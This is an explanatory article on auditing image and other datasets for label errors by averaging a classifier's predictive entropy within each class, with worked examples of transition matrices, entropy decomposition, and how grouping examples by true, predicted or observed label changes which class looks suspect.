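# Using a classifier's uncertainty about each class to find mislabelled training data

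## What are label errors, and what does a classifier's uncertainty measure?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or the pixels of an aerial image into types of crop. Most classifiers learn from training examples that people have already sorted. Each example has an observed label, the class recorded in the dataset, and a true class, the class it really belongs to. A label error is an example where the two differ. Someone auditing a dataset can read the observed labels but seldom knows the true classes, and finding them by hand means labelling the whole dataset again. Auditors therefore look for signs of error that take less work to find. One possible sign is the uncertainty of a classifier trained on the data, because training on wrong labels often makes a classifier more uncertain about the classes involved.

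### How labels go wrong, and how often

*Sanitizing Manufacturing Dataset Labels Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists common causes of label errors: annotators may work from poor information, misperceive what they are labelling, disagree with one another, lack expertise, or make data entry mistakes. Collecting images from the web also causes errors, since a search for "bicycle" can return a cluttered scene full of other objects.

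ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been the standard test of image recognition, has label errors with several causes. According to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, photographs usually got their labels from the search queries that found them, the crowd workers had minimal training, and some classes overlap. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, which most people could not tell from the viper. The team identified the snake by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

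The best-known count of such errors is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which audited the test sets of ten popular image, text and audio datasets. The researchers trained a classifier on each dataset, used its predictions to flag suspicious labels, and showed the flagged examples (or a sample of them, for the two largest datasets with many flags) to five crowd workers each. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with the original label. On average, 51% of the flagged examples were errors. The estimated error rate ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of some 50 million drawings, and averaged at least 3.3%. The true average could be higher because nobody checked the examples that the classifier had not flagged.

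The 2021 figure for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images was about 6%. Volkov and colleagues checked every one of these images with trained annotators and arrived at about 12%. They found 2,763 images whose one valid class was not the recorded one, 1,387 with several valid classes that did not include the recorded one, and 1,886 that showed nothing from the 1,000 classes. Checking every image probably explains much of the increase, but the team also rewrote class definitions as it went, so some of these labels are wrong by a newer standard than the original annotators had. Both counts cover evaluation images, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training set.

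The rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. In object detection datasets, annotators draw a box around each object and name it. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four of these datasets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* and found that wrong class names amounted to 0.1% to 2.6% of the original annotations, while missing boxes amounted to 8.4% to 57.4%. A missing box has no observed label, so it doesn't count as a label error under the definition used here.

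### Describing which classes get mixed up

The noise rate is the share of examples, in one class or in a whole dataset, whose observed label is wrong. It leaves out where the wrong labels went. For that, researchers use a transition matrix, a table T whose entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i ends up on file as class j. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that annotators are likelier to mistake a donkey for a horse than for a car. With invented numbers, that might look like this:

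| True class | Recorded as donkey | Recorded as horse | Recorded as car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Horse | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal gives the proportion of each class that is labelled correctly. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 examples of each true class. Then 200 donkeys, 110 horses and no cars are mislabelled, and the dataset's noise rate is 310 in 3,000, or a little over 10%.

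The error rate for a single class depends on whether one reads the table by true class or by observed label. Of the true donkeys, 20% have a wrong label. The folder of images labelled "donkey" holds 800 donkeys and 100 horses, so about 11% of it is wrong. The "horse" folder has 190 donkeys among its 1,080 images, or nearly 18%. An auditor who opens folders sees the error rates by observed label.

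Most errors in the table are donkeys labelled as horses or horses labelled as donkeys. This is close to pair flipping, in which examples of one class are wrongly given the label of one other class, and sometimes vice versa. Symmetric flipping spreads the wrong labels evenly over all the other classes. With K classes and a noise rate of τ, every entry off the diagonal is τ/(K − 1), so three classes and a noise rate of 0.2 give 0.1 in each. Symmetric flipping is easy to simulate, but real label errors seldom follow this pattern. After their human checks, Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the errors in their ten datasets were mostly systematic confusions between classes.

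A transition matrix simplifies label errors by assigning every donkey the same chance of being labelled "horse", whether the photograph is sharp or unclear. In *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), a study of crowd-sourced damage labels on aerial imagery, an expert committee revised 25.27% of the initial labels on pictures from crewed aircraft and 36.95% of those on lower-resolution satellite pictures, which suggests that the chance of a mistake varies with the image. A matrix also has no row for the 1,886 ImageNet pictures that belong to none of the classes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes the reliance on random or class-by-class flips to a poor understanding of how annotation errors arise. Most experiments still use such flips because the experimenter then knows exactly which labels are wrong.

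### From output probabilities to entropy

Given an input, a neural network classifier does not normally return just a class. Its last step, the softmax, turns the network's raw scores into one probability per class, and the probabilities add up to 1. Predictive entropy condenses that list into a single number that measures how spread out it is:

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

Here p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of the K classes, and a class with probability 0 contributes nothing. Entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. It is 0 when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes are equally likely. For three classes the maximum is ln 3, about 1.10 nats.

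If the model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.98 for donkey, 0.01 for horse and 0.01 for car, the three terms are 0.020, 0.046 and 0.046, and the entropy is 0.11 nats. If it gives a second photograph 0.50 for donkey, 0.48 for horse and 0.02 for car, the terms are 0.347, 0.352 and 0.078, and the entropy is 0.78 nats. This is well below the maximum for three classes because the probability for car is so low. When two classes each get a probability of 0.5, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many other classes the dataset has.

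The entropy calculation doesn't use the observed label. If the dataset labels the second photograph a horse, the model's self-confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the observed label, is 0.48. If the dataset labels it a car, self-confidence falls to 0.02, but the entropy is still 0.78 nats.

### Asking the model more than once

A model's softmax probabilities do not measure how well the training data supports its predictions, as *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) explains. A trained network is one of many functions that would have fitted the training data about as well. Far from that data, these functions can give very different predictions, yet the trained network may still assign a probability of 1 to a class. Measuring this kind of uncertainty requires comparing the predictions of several plausible models, or of several versions of one model.

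A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight (the adjustable numbers inside the network) instead of a single value. The network draws a new set of weights from these distributions for every prediction, so running the same photograph through it a hundred times gives a hundred slightly different lists of probabilities. Computing the exact distributions is infeasible for all but the simplest networks. A common approximation is to fit a bell curve to each weight, which doubles the number of parameters.

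Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced, takes less computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each pass over a photograph uses a different random part of the network. The user averages the results of several passes. The method works on any network trained with dropout and requires extra passes but no retraining.

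The third route is to train several networks separately from different random starting points. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) established such ensembles as a source of uncertainty estimates; until then people had mainly used them to raise accuracy. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) rate deep ensembles above the other two routes. They argue that separately trained networks reach different solutions, whereas dropout and the usual Bayesian approximations only cover the area around one solution and so tend to understate how much the model does not know. Each member of the ensemble needs a full training run, and five members is a common choice.

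### Two kinds of uncertainty

However the user obtains them, repeated predictions make it possible to separate two sources of uncertainty. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) uses a coin to distinguish them. A model trained to predict coin flips should assign a probability of one half to heads and one half to tails, and more data will not improve that prediction. The uncertainty that remains is data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little data to determine the model's weights, and more examples would reduce it.

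Suppose there are S passes, and pass s gives the list of probabilities p⁽ˢ⁾. Write p̄ for the average of the S lists. Three quantities follow:

Predictive entropy = H(p̄)

Expected entropy = (1/S) × [H(p⁽¹⁾) + H(p⁽²⁾) + … + H(p⁽ˢ⁾)]

Mutual information = predictive entropy − expected entropy

The entropy of the passes' average prediction measures total uncertainty. The average of their separate entropies measures data uncertainty, which can remain within each pass even when all the passes agree. Subtracting the second from the first gives mutual information, which measures model uncertainty. It is 0 if every pass gives the same probabilities and grows as their predictions differ more. The name comes from information theory, where mutual information is how much one would expect to learn about the model's weights from being told the label.

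Two photographs with two passes each show the difference. The probabilities are in the order donkey, horse, car.

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar photograph | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

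The two photographs have the same average probabilities and therefore the same predictive entropy. On the blurred photograph, both passes divide the probability between the animals in the same way, so all the uncertainty counts as data uncertainty. On the unfamiliar one, each pass gives one animal a fairly high probability, but the animal differs between passes, so slightly more than half of the uncertainty is model uncertainty. The two parts appear to add up to 0.70 only because they are rounded. Neither part can be negative, so when the predictive entropy is low, both parts are low.

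Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can fall on either side depending on the type of model and the features it receives. For example, if an image is too blurry for any model to classify, the uncertainty is irreducible until someone supplies a sharper image. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which kind of uncertainty wrong labels cause. A first guess is that they cause irreducible uncertainty, because if annotators split identical animals between "donkey" and "horse", the labels are as unpredictable as coin flips for any model that learns from them.

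### The proposal: average by class

Each of these numbers describes a single example. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) argues that one number per example also hides which classes are responsible for the uncertainty. For instance, mutual information could be 0.3 nats whether the model is uncertain between two harmless diagnoses or between a harmless one and a dangerous one. The paper therefore divides each example's model uncertainty among the classes.

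A cruder way to audit labels is to group the examples by class and average the uncertainty within each group. This average is the class uncertainty, and it can use predictive entropy or either of its two parts. In *Bayesian neural networks to analyse hyperspectral datasets using uncertainty metrics* (2022), Alcolea and Resano did this for five standard datasets of hyperspectral images, which are satellite or aerial pictures that record each pixel in a hundred or more narrow bands of wavelength. They trained a small Bayesian network to classify the pixels, ran it 100 times on each pixel and averaged the results by class. Uncertainty varied a great deal between classes, and in the Indian Pines dataset one class had 3.5 times the average.

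Alcolea and Resano interpreted such a peak in a class's uncertainty as a sign of a problem with the data and offered three explanations: the class resembles another one, it has too few labelled pixels, or some of its labels are wrong. When they deliberately mixed the labels of two classes, the uncertainty of both rose. The proposal examined here applies their reasoning to audit a suspect dataset by training a classifier on it, computing the uncertainty of each class, and having a person inspect the labels of classes with unusually high uncertainty.

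## Why would wrong labels raise the uncertainty of a whole class?

A classifier learns to predict the label that an example would have in its training data, mistakes included. If annotators labelled one donkey in five as a horse, a well-fitted model gives every clear photograph of a donkey a probability of about 0.8 for donkey and 0.2 for horse. All the donkeys then have the same raised entropy, whether or not their own labels are right. Anyone who knows the transition matrix can calculate the expected rise.

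### What cross-entropy loss favours

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. Classifiers normally use cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the observed label. The loss is 0 if q is 1, 0.69 if q is 0.5 and 4.6 if q is 0.01, so a confident prediction that disagrees with the label has a high loss. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, point out that this loss is exactly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labels. Because the formula doesn't include the true class, minimising the loss makes the observed labels as probable as possible, even when they are wrong.

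Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of donkeys that look alike to the model, and that 80 have the label "donkey" and 20 the label "horse". Since the model can't tell the photographs apart, it has to give all of them the same probability q for donkey and 1 − q for horse. The average loss is then −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q), which takes these values:

| Probability given to donkey | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
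|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives "donkey" a probability of 0.8, the share of the photographs with that label. A model that gives "donkey" a probability of 0.99 identifies the animal correctly in all 100 photographs, but its loss is nearly twice the minimum because each of the 20 "horse" labels adds 4.6 to the total loss.

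The minimum loss of 0.50 is also the entropy of an 80/20 split. In general, the average cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the label frequencies plus a term that measures how far the predictions are from those frequencies, and this term is zero only when the two match. Some other losses, such as squared error, have their minimum at the same probabilities.

### Reading the predictions off the transition matrix

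The frequencies of the observed labels depend on two things: what the example really is, and how annotators treat examples of that kind. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, combine them in one equation. For an input x and K classes,

p(observed = j | x) = T_1j × p(true = 1 | x) + T_2j × p(true = 2 | x) + … + T_Kj × p(true = K | x)

Each term multiplies the probability that x belongs to some class by the probability that annotators record that class as j. A network that perfectly fits the observed labels outputs the left-hand side.

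If a photograph plainly shows a donkey, the probability that its true class is donkey is 1, and every other term on the right drops out, leaving the donkey row of the transition matrix. In the previous section's invented matrix, that row was 0.80 for donkey, 0.19 for horse and 0.01 for car, so those are the model's probabilities for every clear donkey. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) call such predictions "ideal" in *Confident Learning*, a method for finding label errors. Under their ideal condition, a three-class model produces only three different lists of probabilities, however many photographs it classifies.

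The class uncertainty is then the entropy of the class's row. For the invented matrix, this is 0.54 nats for donkeys, 0.38 for horses and 0 for cars. With correct labels, all three would be 0. Wrong labels raise the entropy of the mislabelled examples' true class. If annotators sometimes labelled donkeys as horses but never the reverse, the horse row would be 0, 1, 0, and clear photographs of horses would still have an entropy of 0, even though some images labelled "horse" showed donkeys.

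Researchers have tested whether trained networks output these rows, because they could then estimate the matrix from a network and use it to correct the training. Patrini and colleagues trained networks on deliberately corrupted labels. For each class, they took an image to which the network gave one of the highest probabilities for that class, assumed it was a clear example, and used the network's probabilities for all classes on that image as the row of the matrix. The estimated matrix was often close to the one they had used to corrupt the labels, but it was poor on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, possibly because there are few images per class.

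In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) took a few examples whose true class they knew and averaged a network's predictions over the examples in each class. Each average estimated one row of a matrix, which gives how often examples of that class receive each label. They then trained a second network with the estimated matrix built into its loss. On handwritten digits, when all the wrong labels in a class went to a single other class and 5% of the data had trusted labels, this lowered the test error, averaged over all noise strengths, from 50.1% to 3.4%. A badly wrong estimate could hardly have helped so much, so the average prediction for each class must have been fairly close to the true row.

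### How much entropy a given noise rate produces

The entropy of a row has two parts. Let τ be the noise rate of the class. Then

entropy of the row = −(1 − τ) ln(1 − τ) − τ ln τ + τ × (entropy of the wrong labels among themselves)

The first two terms measure uncertainty about whether the label is wrong. The last term measures uncertainty about which wrong label it is, weighted by τ, the share of examples with wrong labels. Under pair flipping, all the wrong labels are the same, so the last term is 0. Under symmetric flipping over ten classes, the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine alternatives and have an entropy of ln 9, or 2.20 nats.

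| Noise rate | Pair flipping (nats) | Share of the pair maximum, ln 2 | Symmetric flipping, ten classes (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 29% | 0.31 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 47% | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 72% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 100% | 1.79 |

With ten classes and a noise rate of 20%, errors scattered evenly across the other classes produce almost twice the entropy of errors that all go to one class. The model gives the true class a probability of 0.8 in both cases, but in the scattered case it divides the remaining 0.2 among the nine other classes, at about 0.02 each, and small probabilities add a lot of entropy for their size. The gap grows with the number of classes. With 100 classes, scattered errors at the same noise rate give 1.42 nats.

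Experimenters who want uncertain data add wrong labels on purpose. Toure and Stephens, for instance, randomly replaced between 10% and 50% of the labels in two ten-class image collections and left the images unchanged. According to the formula, a clear image in such a collection should have an entropy between about 0.5 and 1.8 nats.

Since real errors are mostly confusions between particular classes, an auditor should expect figures closer to those for pair flipping.

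The table also shows that entropy rises fastest at low noise rates. Under pair flipping, the first 5 percentage points of wrong labels add 0.20 nats, whereas going from 20% to 50% adds only 0.19. This is because entropy multiplies each class's probability by its negative logarithm, which is large when the probability is small. At a noise rate of 5%, the wrong class contributes 0.05 × 3.0, or 0.15 nats, while the correct class, though nineteen times as probable, contributes only 0.05. Even a noise rate of 1% gives 0.056 nats, 8% of the maximum for two classes. Whether an auditor would notice such a rise depends on how uncertain the class was to begin with.

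### Why the correctly labelled examples become uncertain too

The model gives all 100 donkeys the same probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, because the equation uses the image and the transition matrix but not the label that each photograph happened to get. The entropy is therefore 0.50 nats for the 80 donkeys with the right label and for the 20 with the wrong one. If only the 20 mislabelled donkeys became uncertain, the class average would rise to just 0.10 nats.

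Averaging the entropy over a class makes sense because all of the class's examples contribute to the rise. For the same reason, the entropy doesn't indicate which 20 photographs someone should relabel.

A 2026 experiment on image classifiers is consistent with this second point. In *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, Scott, Luo and Ho (2026) trained networks in a federated setting, in which several parties (here ten simulated ones) train one model without pooling their data. They gave random wrong labels to between 20% and 60% of the examples held by some of the parties. They then measured how often a randomly chosen mislabelled example had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one from the same party. Guessing would give 0.50. Every uncertainty measure they tried, including expected entropy and mutual information, scored 0.49 or 0.50 on both datasets, one of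 small photographs and one of house numbers.

The derivation predicts such a tie, but a tie would also occur if the flips had left the network equally certain about all the examples. Scott and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Their wrong labels were scattered over the other classes, so the true class could remain the most common label by a wide margin, and they think the network stayed confident about the images. They add that always flipping labels to the same wrong class could change the result. Their comparison therefore supports the claim that flipped and correctly labelled examples look alike, but it does not show how much either group's uncertainty rose.

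The tie need not hold throughout training. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the entropy of individual medical images from one pass through the data to the next. Entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled images but stayed relatively high for mislabelled ones. Midway through training, a network has not yet settled on the frequencies that the derivation assumes, and a wrong label conflicts with what the network is learning from similar images.

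### What the derivation assumes

Wrong labels raise the uncertainty of a whole class only if the network learns how frequent each label is rather than memorising individual labels. In the example, the 100 donkeys shared one prediction because the model could not tell them apart. A large network can tell them apart, so it can bring its training loss below 0.50, and almost to 0, by giving each photograph's label a probability near 1. Nothing in the standard loss prevents this. Kapoor and colleagues describe two people with the same data, one who knows that some labels are wrong and one who knows that all are right. The first would want a model that ignores the wrong labels and the second a model that fits every label, yet in practice both might train the same Bayesian network, because the standard classifier has no setting for how noisy the labels are.

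This memorisation is common. *A Second Opinion for Every Label* (2026) compared networks on photographs with real annotation errors. Networks scored on their own training images had memorised 64% of the wrong labels, while networks scored on images they had not seen predicted 13% of them. Northcutt and colleagues require the predictions used in confident learning to be for examples held out of training.

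Even on held-out images, however, a network may not express the label frequencies as probabilities. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, labelled 30% of the dogs in a training set as cats and trained a network until it fitted every label. On new images, the network called roughly 30% of the dogs cats and treated the other classes as before. It had reproduced the dogs' row of the transition matrix in how often it chose each class. Nakkiran and Bansal recorded only these choices and not the network's probabilities, so we can't tell how uncertain it was. A network that made all of these choices with full confidence would have an entropy of 0 for every dog, and so an average entropy of 0 for the class, although its average prediction would still be 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat. Hendrycks and colleagues also averaged predictions over a class, so their success in recovering the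 matrix doesn't show that the individual predictions were uncertain.

Using a transition matrix also means assuming that errors depend on the true class and not on the image. Patrini and colleagues call this an approximation that suits narrow categories, such as breeds of dog, which an untrained annotator can't distinguish in any photograph. When errors do depend on the image, they are concentrated in certain examples. If most of the wrong labels are on blurred donkeys, a well-fitted model is uncertain about those images and fairly certain about the rest, so the average uncertainty for the class is lower than the entropy of its row in the matrix.

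Finally, the classes must be easy to tell apart when the labels are right. Patrini and colleagues need only one clear example of each class to estimate the matrix, but the class uncertainty equals the entropy of the row only if almost all the examples are clear. A poor photograph might have a 0.6 chance of showing a donkey and a 0.4 chance of showing a horse. With perfect labels, the model's entropy for this photograph would be 0.67 nats. The invented matrix changes the probabilities to 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01, which have an entropy of 0.74. The label errors therefore add 0.07 nats here, compared with 0.54 for a clear donkey, so wrong labels raise uncertainty less in classes that naturally overlap.

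### A network trained with 10% wrong labels

*Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models* (Ding, Pereira and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of how label errors spread out a network's probabilities. The team used 30-second pulse recordings made with a light sensor, as in smartwatches. Annotators had sorted more than 78,000 of these recordings, from 3,764 intensive-care patients, into good and bad quality. The team discarded the recordings that the annotators were unsure about, which helped keep the two classes apart. They trained one network on the original labels and three more on altered copies, flipping a random 10% of all labels in the first copy, of the "good" labels in the second, and of the "bad" labels in the third.

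*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves that, with two classes, a network perfectly fitted to the noisy labels outputs the true probability of a class multiplied by one minus the sum of the two flip rates, plus the rate at which labels flip into that class. With 10% random flips, this is 0.8 times the true probability plus 0.1. The network's predictions therefore always lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and a recording that would have had an entropy of 0 has 0.33 nats.

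Ding and colleagues tested the four networks on 2,683 recordings from 13 other patients. They also knew what proportion of each 30-second recording was corrupted. The network trained on the original labels gave nearly every recording with any corruption a probability close to 0 of being good. When 10% of the labels had been flipped, in any of the three ways, the outputs were much more dispersed, and recordings with no corruption got a wide range of probabilities. Accuracy hardly fell. The three networks trained on flipped labels still classified about 97% of the test recordings correctly, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy could easily have missed the errors.

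The probabilities changed in the direction that the derivation predicts. When the team flipped bad recordings to good, for example, some corrupted recordings got a higher probability of being good. The details fit less well. Random flips should have moved the outputs towards 0.1 and 0.9, but the plots showed a broad scatter. Flipping only bad recordings to good should have left the clean, good ones as certain as before, but their probabilities spread out too. The original labels may also have contained errors, because the five annotators agreed well but not perfectly on a trial set of 100 recordings. Ding and colleagues caution that their definition of a good recording was unusually strict and that they studied only two classes. They plotted the probabilities without calculating an entropy or averaging it by class, so their results can't be compared directly with the 0.33 nats in the table.

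## How is a class's uncertainty calculated, and which examples count towards it?

Most steps in calculating a class's uncertainty are routine, but deciding which class an example counts towards is harder, because that choice can change which class looks suspect.

### Getting a held-out prediction for every example

Because networks can memorise wrong labels, the auditor needs held-out predictions, which cross-validation provides for a whole dataset. The auditor might split the data into four parts, train a model on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every part has been predicted. Jakubik and colleagues do this with stratified parts, which all have the same mix of observed labels, and then pool the predictions. Wrong labels in the held-out part don't affect the entropy, so any rise in uncertainty comes from errors in the other three parts.

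A random split can fail when the data contains groups of related examples. If photographs of the same donkey land on both sides of the split, the model has trained on images very similar to the held-out ones. Keeping each group on one side avoids this. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) tested whether this mattered for bone marrow cells from ten donors. When they held out all the cells of one donor, accuracy and uncertainty stayed about the same as with a random split. But their input data came from a model trained to remove differences between donors, so other datasets may behave differently.

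Some researchers skip the held-out step. Baltaci, Oksuz and colleagues (2023), in *Class Uncertainty*, trained five networks on a whole training set and measured entropy on the same examples. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared the two approaches for finding individual wrong labels and found that held-out predictions did not consistently help. The strongest method in their benchmark averaged a network's predictions over all its passes through the training data, including the early ones, before it had memorised much. This takes several fewer training runs than cross-validation. But the benchmark's scores measure disagreement with the observed label, and entropy calculated from that average would also include the early stage when a network is unsure about everything. Cross-validation is the safer choice for class uncertainty until someone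 compares the two methods.

With a very small network, it may hardly matter whether uncertainty is calculated on training or test examples. Alcolea and Resano used a network with 48 hidden units, and on each of their five datasets its average uncertainty on the training pixels was within 0.02 nats of its average on the test pixels.

### From repeated passes to a class average

The auditor then calculates the predictive entropy of each held-out example from S passes. Jakubik and colleagues made five passes, while Alcolea and Resano made 100. Saran and colleagues tested how many are enough, using networks that predict which proteins bind to a stretch of RNA. They ranked the sequences by how much the passes disagreed, first with all 100 passes and then with a subset, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With five passes,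 tau was 0.81 for a Bayesian network and 0.78 for Monte Carlo dropout. With 50 passes, it was 0.93 and 0.91. These figures are slightly inflated because each subset was part of the full set.

Noise affects a class average less than a ranking of single examples, because random errors in the individual entropies partly cancel. Averaging over examples does not correct the bias from using a small number of passes, which makes the model appear to disagree with itself less than it does. Mutual information measures this disagreement, and a single pass always gives a value of 0. When the disagreement is small, S passes recover about 1 − 1/S of the mutual information on average, so five passes miss about a fifth of it and 100 passes about 1%. Predictive entropy is too low by the same number of nats. The auditor should therefore use the same number of passes for every class and every model.

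The dropout settings must stay the same too, because they can greatly change the measured uncertainty. Saran and colleagues measured a class's uncertainty as the standard deviation of its probability across passes. On simulated DNA sequences, the median uncertainty was about 0.00002 with dropout active only in the last layer at the training rate, and 0.16 with dropout active in all layers at a higher rate. Accuracy was 94% to 95% in both cases.

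The class uncertainty is then the ordinary mean. If n_c examples count towards class c, and H₁ to H_n are their entropies,

class uncertainty of c = (1/n_c) × (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_n)

Baltaci and colleagues use this formula, then divide each class's result by the total over all classes. The resulting shares suit their purpose of deciding how much weight each class should get in training. They are less useful to an auditor because they stay the same if the uncertainty of every class rises from 0.1 to 0.5 nats.

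To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, the auditor can divide the entropy by ln K, the largest value possible with K classes. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) does this to put entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. Alcolea and Resano's dataset averages of 0.2 to 0.4 nats were between 7.5% and 14.5% of the maximum. The division can mislead when only two classes are mixed up with each other, because a complete mix-up gives 0.69 nats, which is 32% of the maximum with nine classes but 25% with sixteen. The entropy in nats is therefore worth reporting as well.

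### How precise is the average?

Small classes give unreliable averages, so each average needs a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the entropies in the class divided by the square root of n_c. Classes in the Indian Pines dataset range from 20 to 2,455 labelled pixels. If every pixel had a held-out prediction and the entropies in each class had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard error would be 0.11 nats for the smallest class and 0.01 for the largest.

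In Indian Pines, the class with 20 pixels had an uncertainty of about 1.2 nats, which is 3.5 times the average of 0.35 and too far above it for an error of that size to explain. However, the network had only ten pixels to learn the class from, which may be enough to explain the high uncertainty.

The standard error also treats the examples as independent, although neighbouring pixels from one field resemble each other, and it ignores the randomness of training. Saran and colleagues trained each of their models five times from different random starting points. In one comparison of two training sets, a Bayesian network's uncertainty about one type of blood cell rose in two runs and fell in three. If resources allow, an auditor should repeat the whole procedure a few times and check that the same classes rank highest.

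### Three ways to group the examples

An example can count towards its true class, its predicted class (the one with the highest average probability) or its observed label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of image classifiers, averages entropy over the test examples in each class, which is their true class if the test labels are right. Baltaci and colleagues group training examples by observed label. Saran and colleagues mostly use the uncertainty of the predicted class. If the labels are correct and the model is accurate, the three groupings are nearly the same.

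When the groupings differ, the choice of which examples to count can reverse a result. Saran and colleagues trained networks on a balanced set of RNA sequences, and again on a set with about ten times as many examples for one protein, MBNL1. They tested both versions on the same 574 sequences. Among the sequences that the first Bayesian network had assigned to MBNL1, the typical uncertainty fell by about 60% with the extra data. But over all 574 sequences, which is not one of the three groupings above, the uncertainty of MBNL1's probability rose about sevenfold. One plausible reason is that the extra data made the network more certain about typical MBNL1 sequences and more likely to give MBNL1 some probability for the others.

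Label errors cause a similar problem. Suppose classes A and B have 1,000 images each, and annotators labelled 200 of the A images as B but made no other mistakes. As with the 100 donkeys, a perfectly fitted model gives every A image a probability of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which is an entropy of 0.50 nats. Every B image has an entropy of 0 nats.

| Grouping | Images under A | Uncertainty of A | Images under B | Uncertainty of B |
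|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Predicted class | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Observed label | 800 | 0.50 | 1,200 | 0.08 |

The first two rows agree because the model predicts the true class of every image. In the third row, the 200 mislabelled images are counted in B instead, along with 1,000 images that have an entropy of 0, so B's average entropy is 200 × 0.50 / 1,200, or about 0.08.

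Class A has by far the highest uncertainty in every row, but all 200 wrong labels are in the "B" folder, where they make up one image in six. An auditor who checked only the "A" folder would find only its 800 correct labels. High uncertainty indicates which class lost examples, so the auditor also has to check the class that received them.

If 200 B images were also mislabelled as A, both classes would have 0.50 nats under any grouping, and each folder would contain 200 errors. Alcolea and Resano mixed the labels of their two classes in both directions, so their experiment could not reveal the problem.

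### Finding the partner class

The model's average probabilities over the A images can identify the partner class. The missing examples probably went to the class with the second-highest average, here B. Jakubik and colleagues calculate the same kind of average, grouped by observed label, to measure how similar two classes look to a model. They use this similarity to decide which labels to swap when they create artificial errors.

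An auditor should expect some confusion between classes even when few labels are wrong. Jakubik and colleagues trained a network on the original labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Over the test images labelled "airplane", the average probability was 0.027 for ship, 0.019 for bird and at most 0.010 for any other class. They suspect that seaplanes explain the confusion with ships. An average probability of 0.2 for another class would stand out clearly against these values. But if annotators mislabelled only 2% of a class, the average could be about 0.02, which resemblance alone could also produce.

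### A published average by observed label

The 2025 journal version of Jakubik and colleagues' paper contains an average of this kind, which they call an entropy threshold. For each class j,

te_j = (1/number of examples with observed label j) × (sum of their entropies)

The entropies come from held-out predictions with five dropout passes. The formula is the same as for class uncertainty grouped by observed label. Jakubik and colleagues use te_j to judge single examples, as an extra condition in confident learning, rather than comparing it between classes to find a suspect one.

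Confident learning counts a label as a likely error when the model gives another class at least as much probability as it gives that class on average for examples labelled with it. The extra condition is that the example's entropy, which measures the model's overall uncertainty, must be no higher than the threshold te_j for its observed label j.

In the example of A and B, te_A is 0.50 and te_B is 0.08. The 200 mislabelled images have a probability of 0.8 for A, which equals the average self-confidence of the images labelled A, so they just meet the original condition. However, their entropy of 0.50 is far above te_B, so the extra condition rejects all 200, even though the predictions are ideal and these are exactly the labels the method should find.

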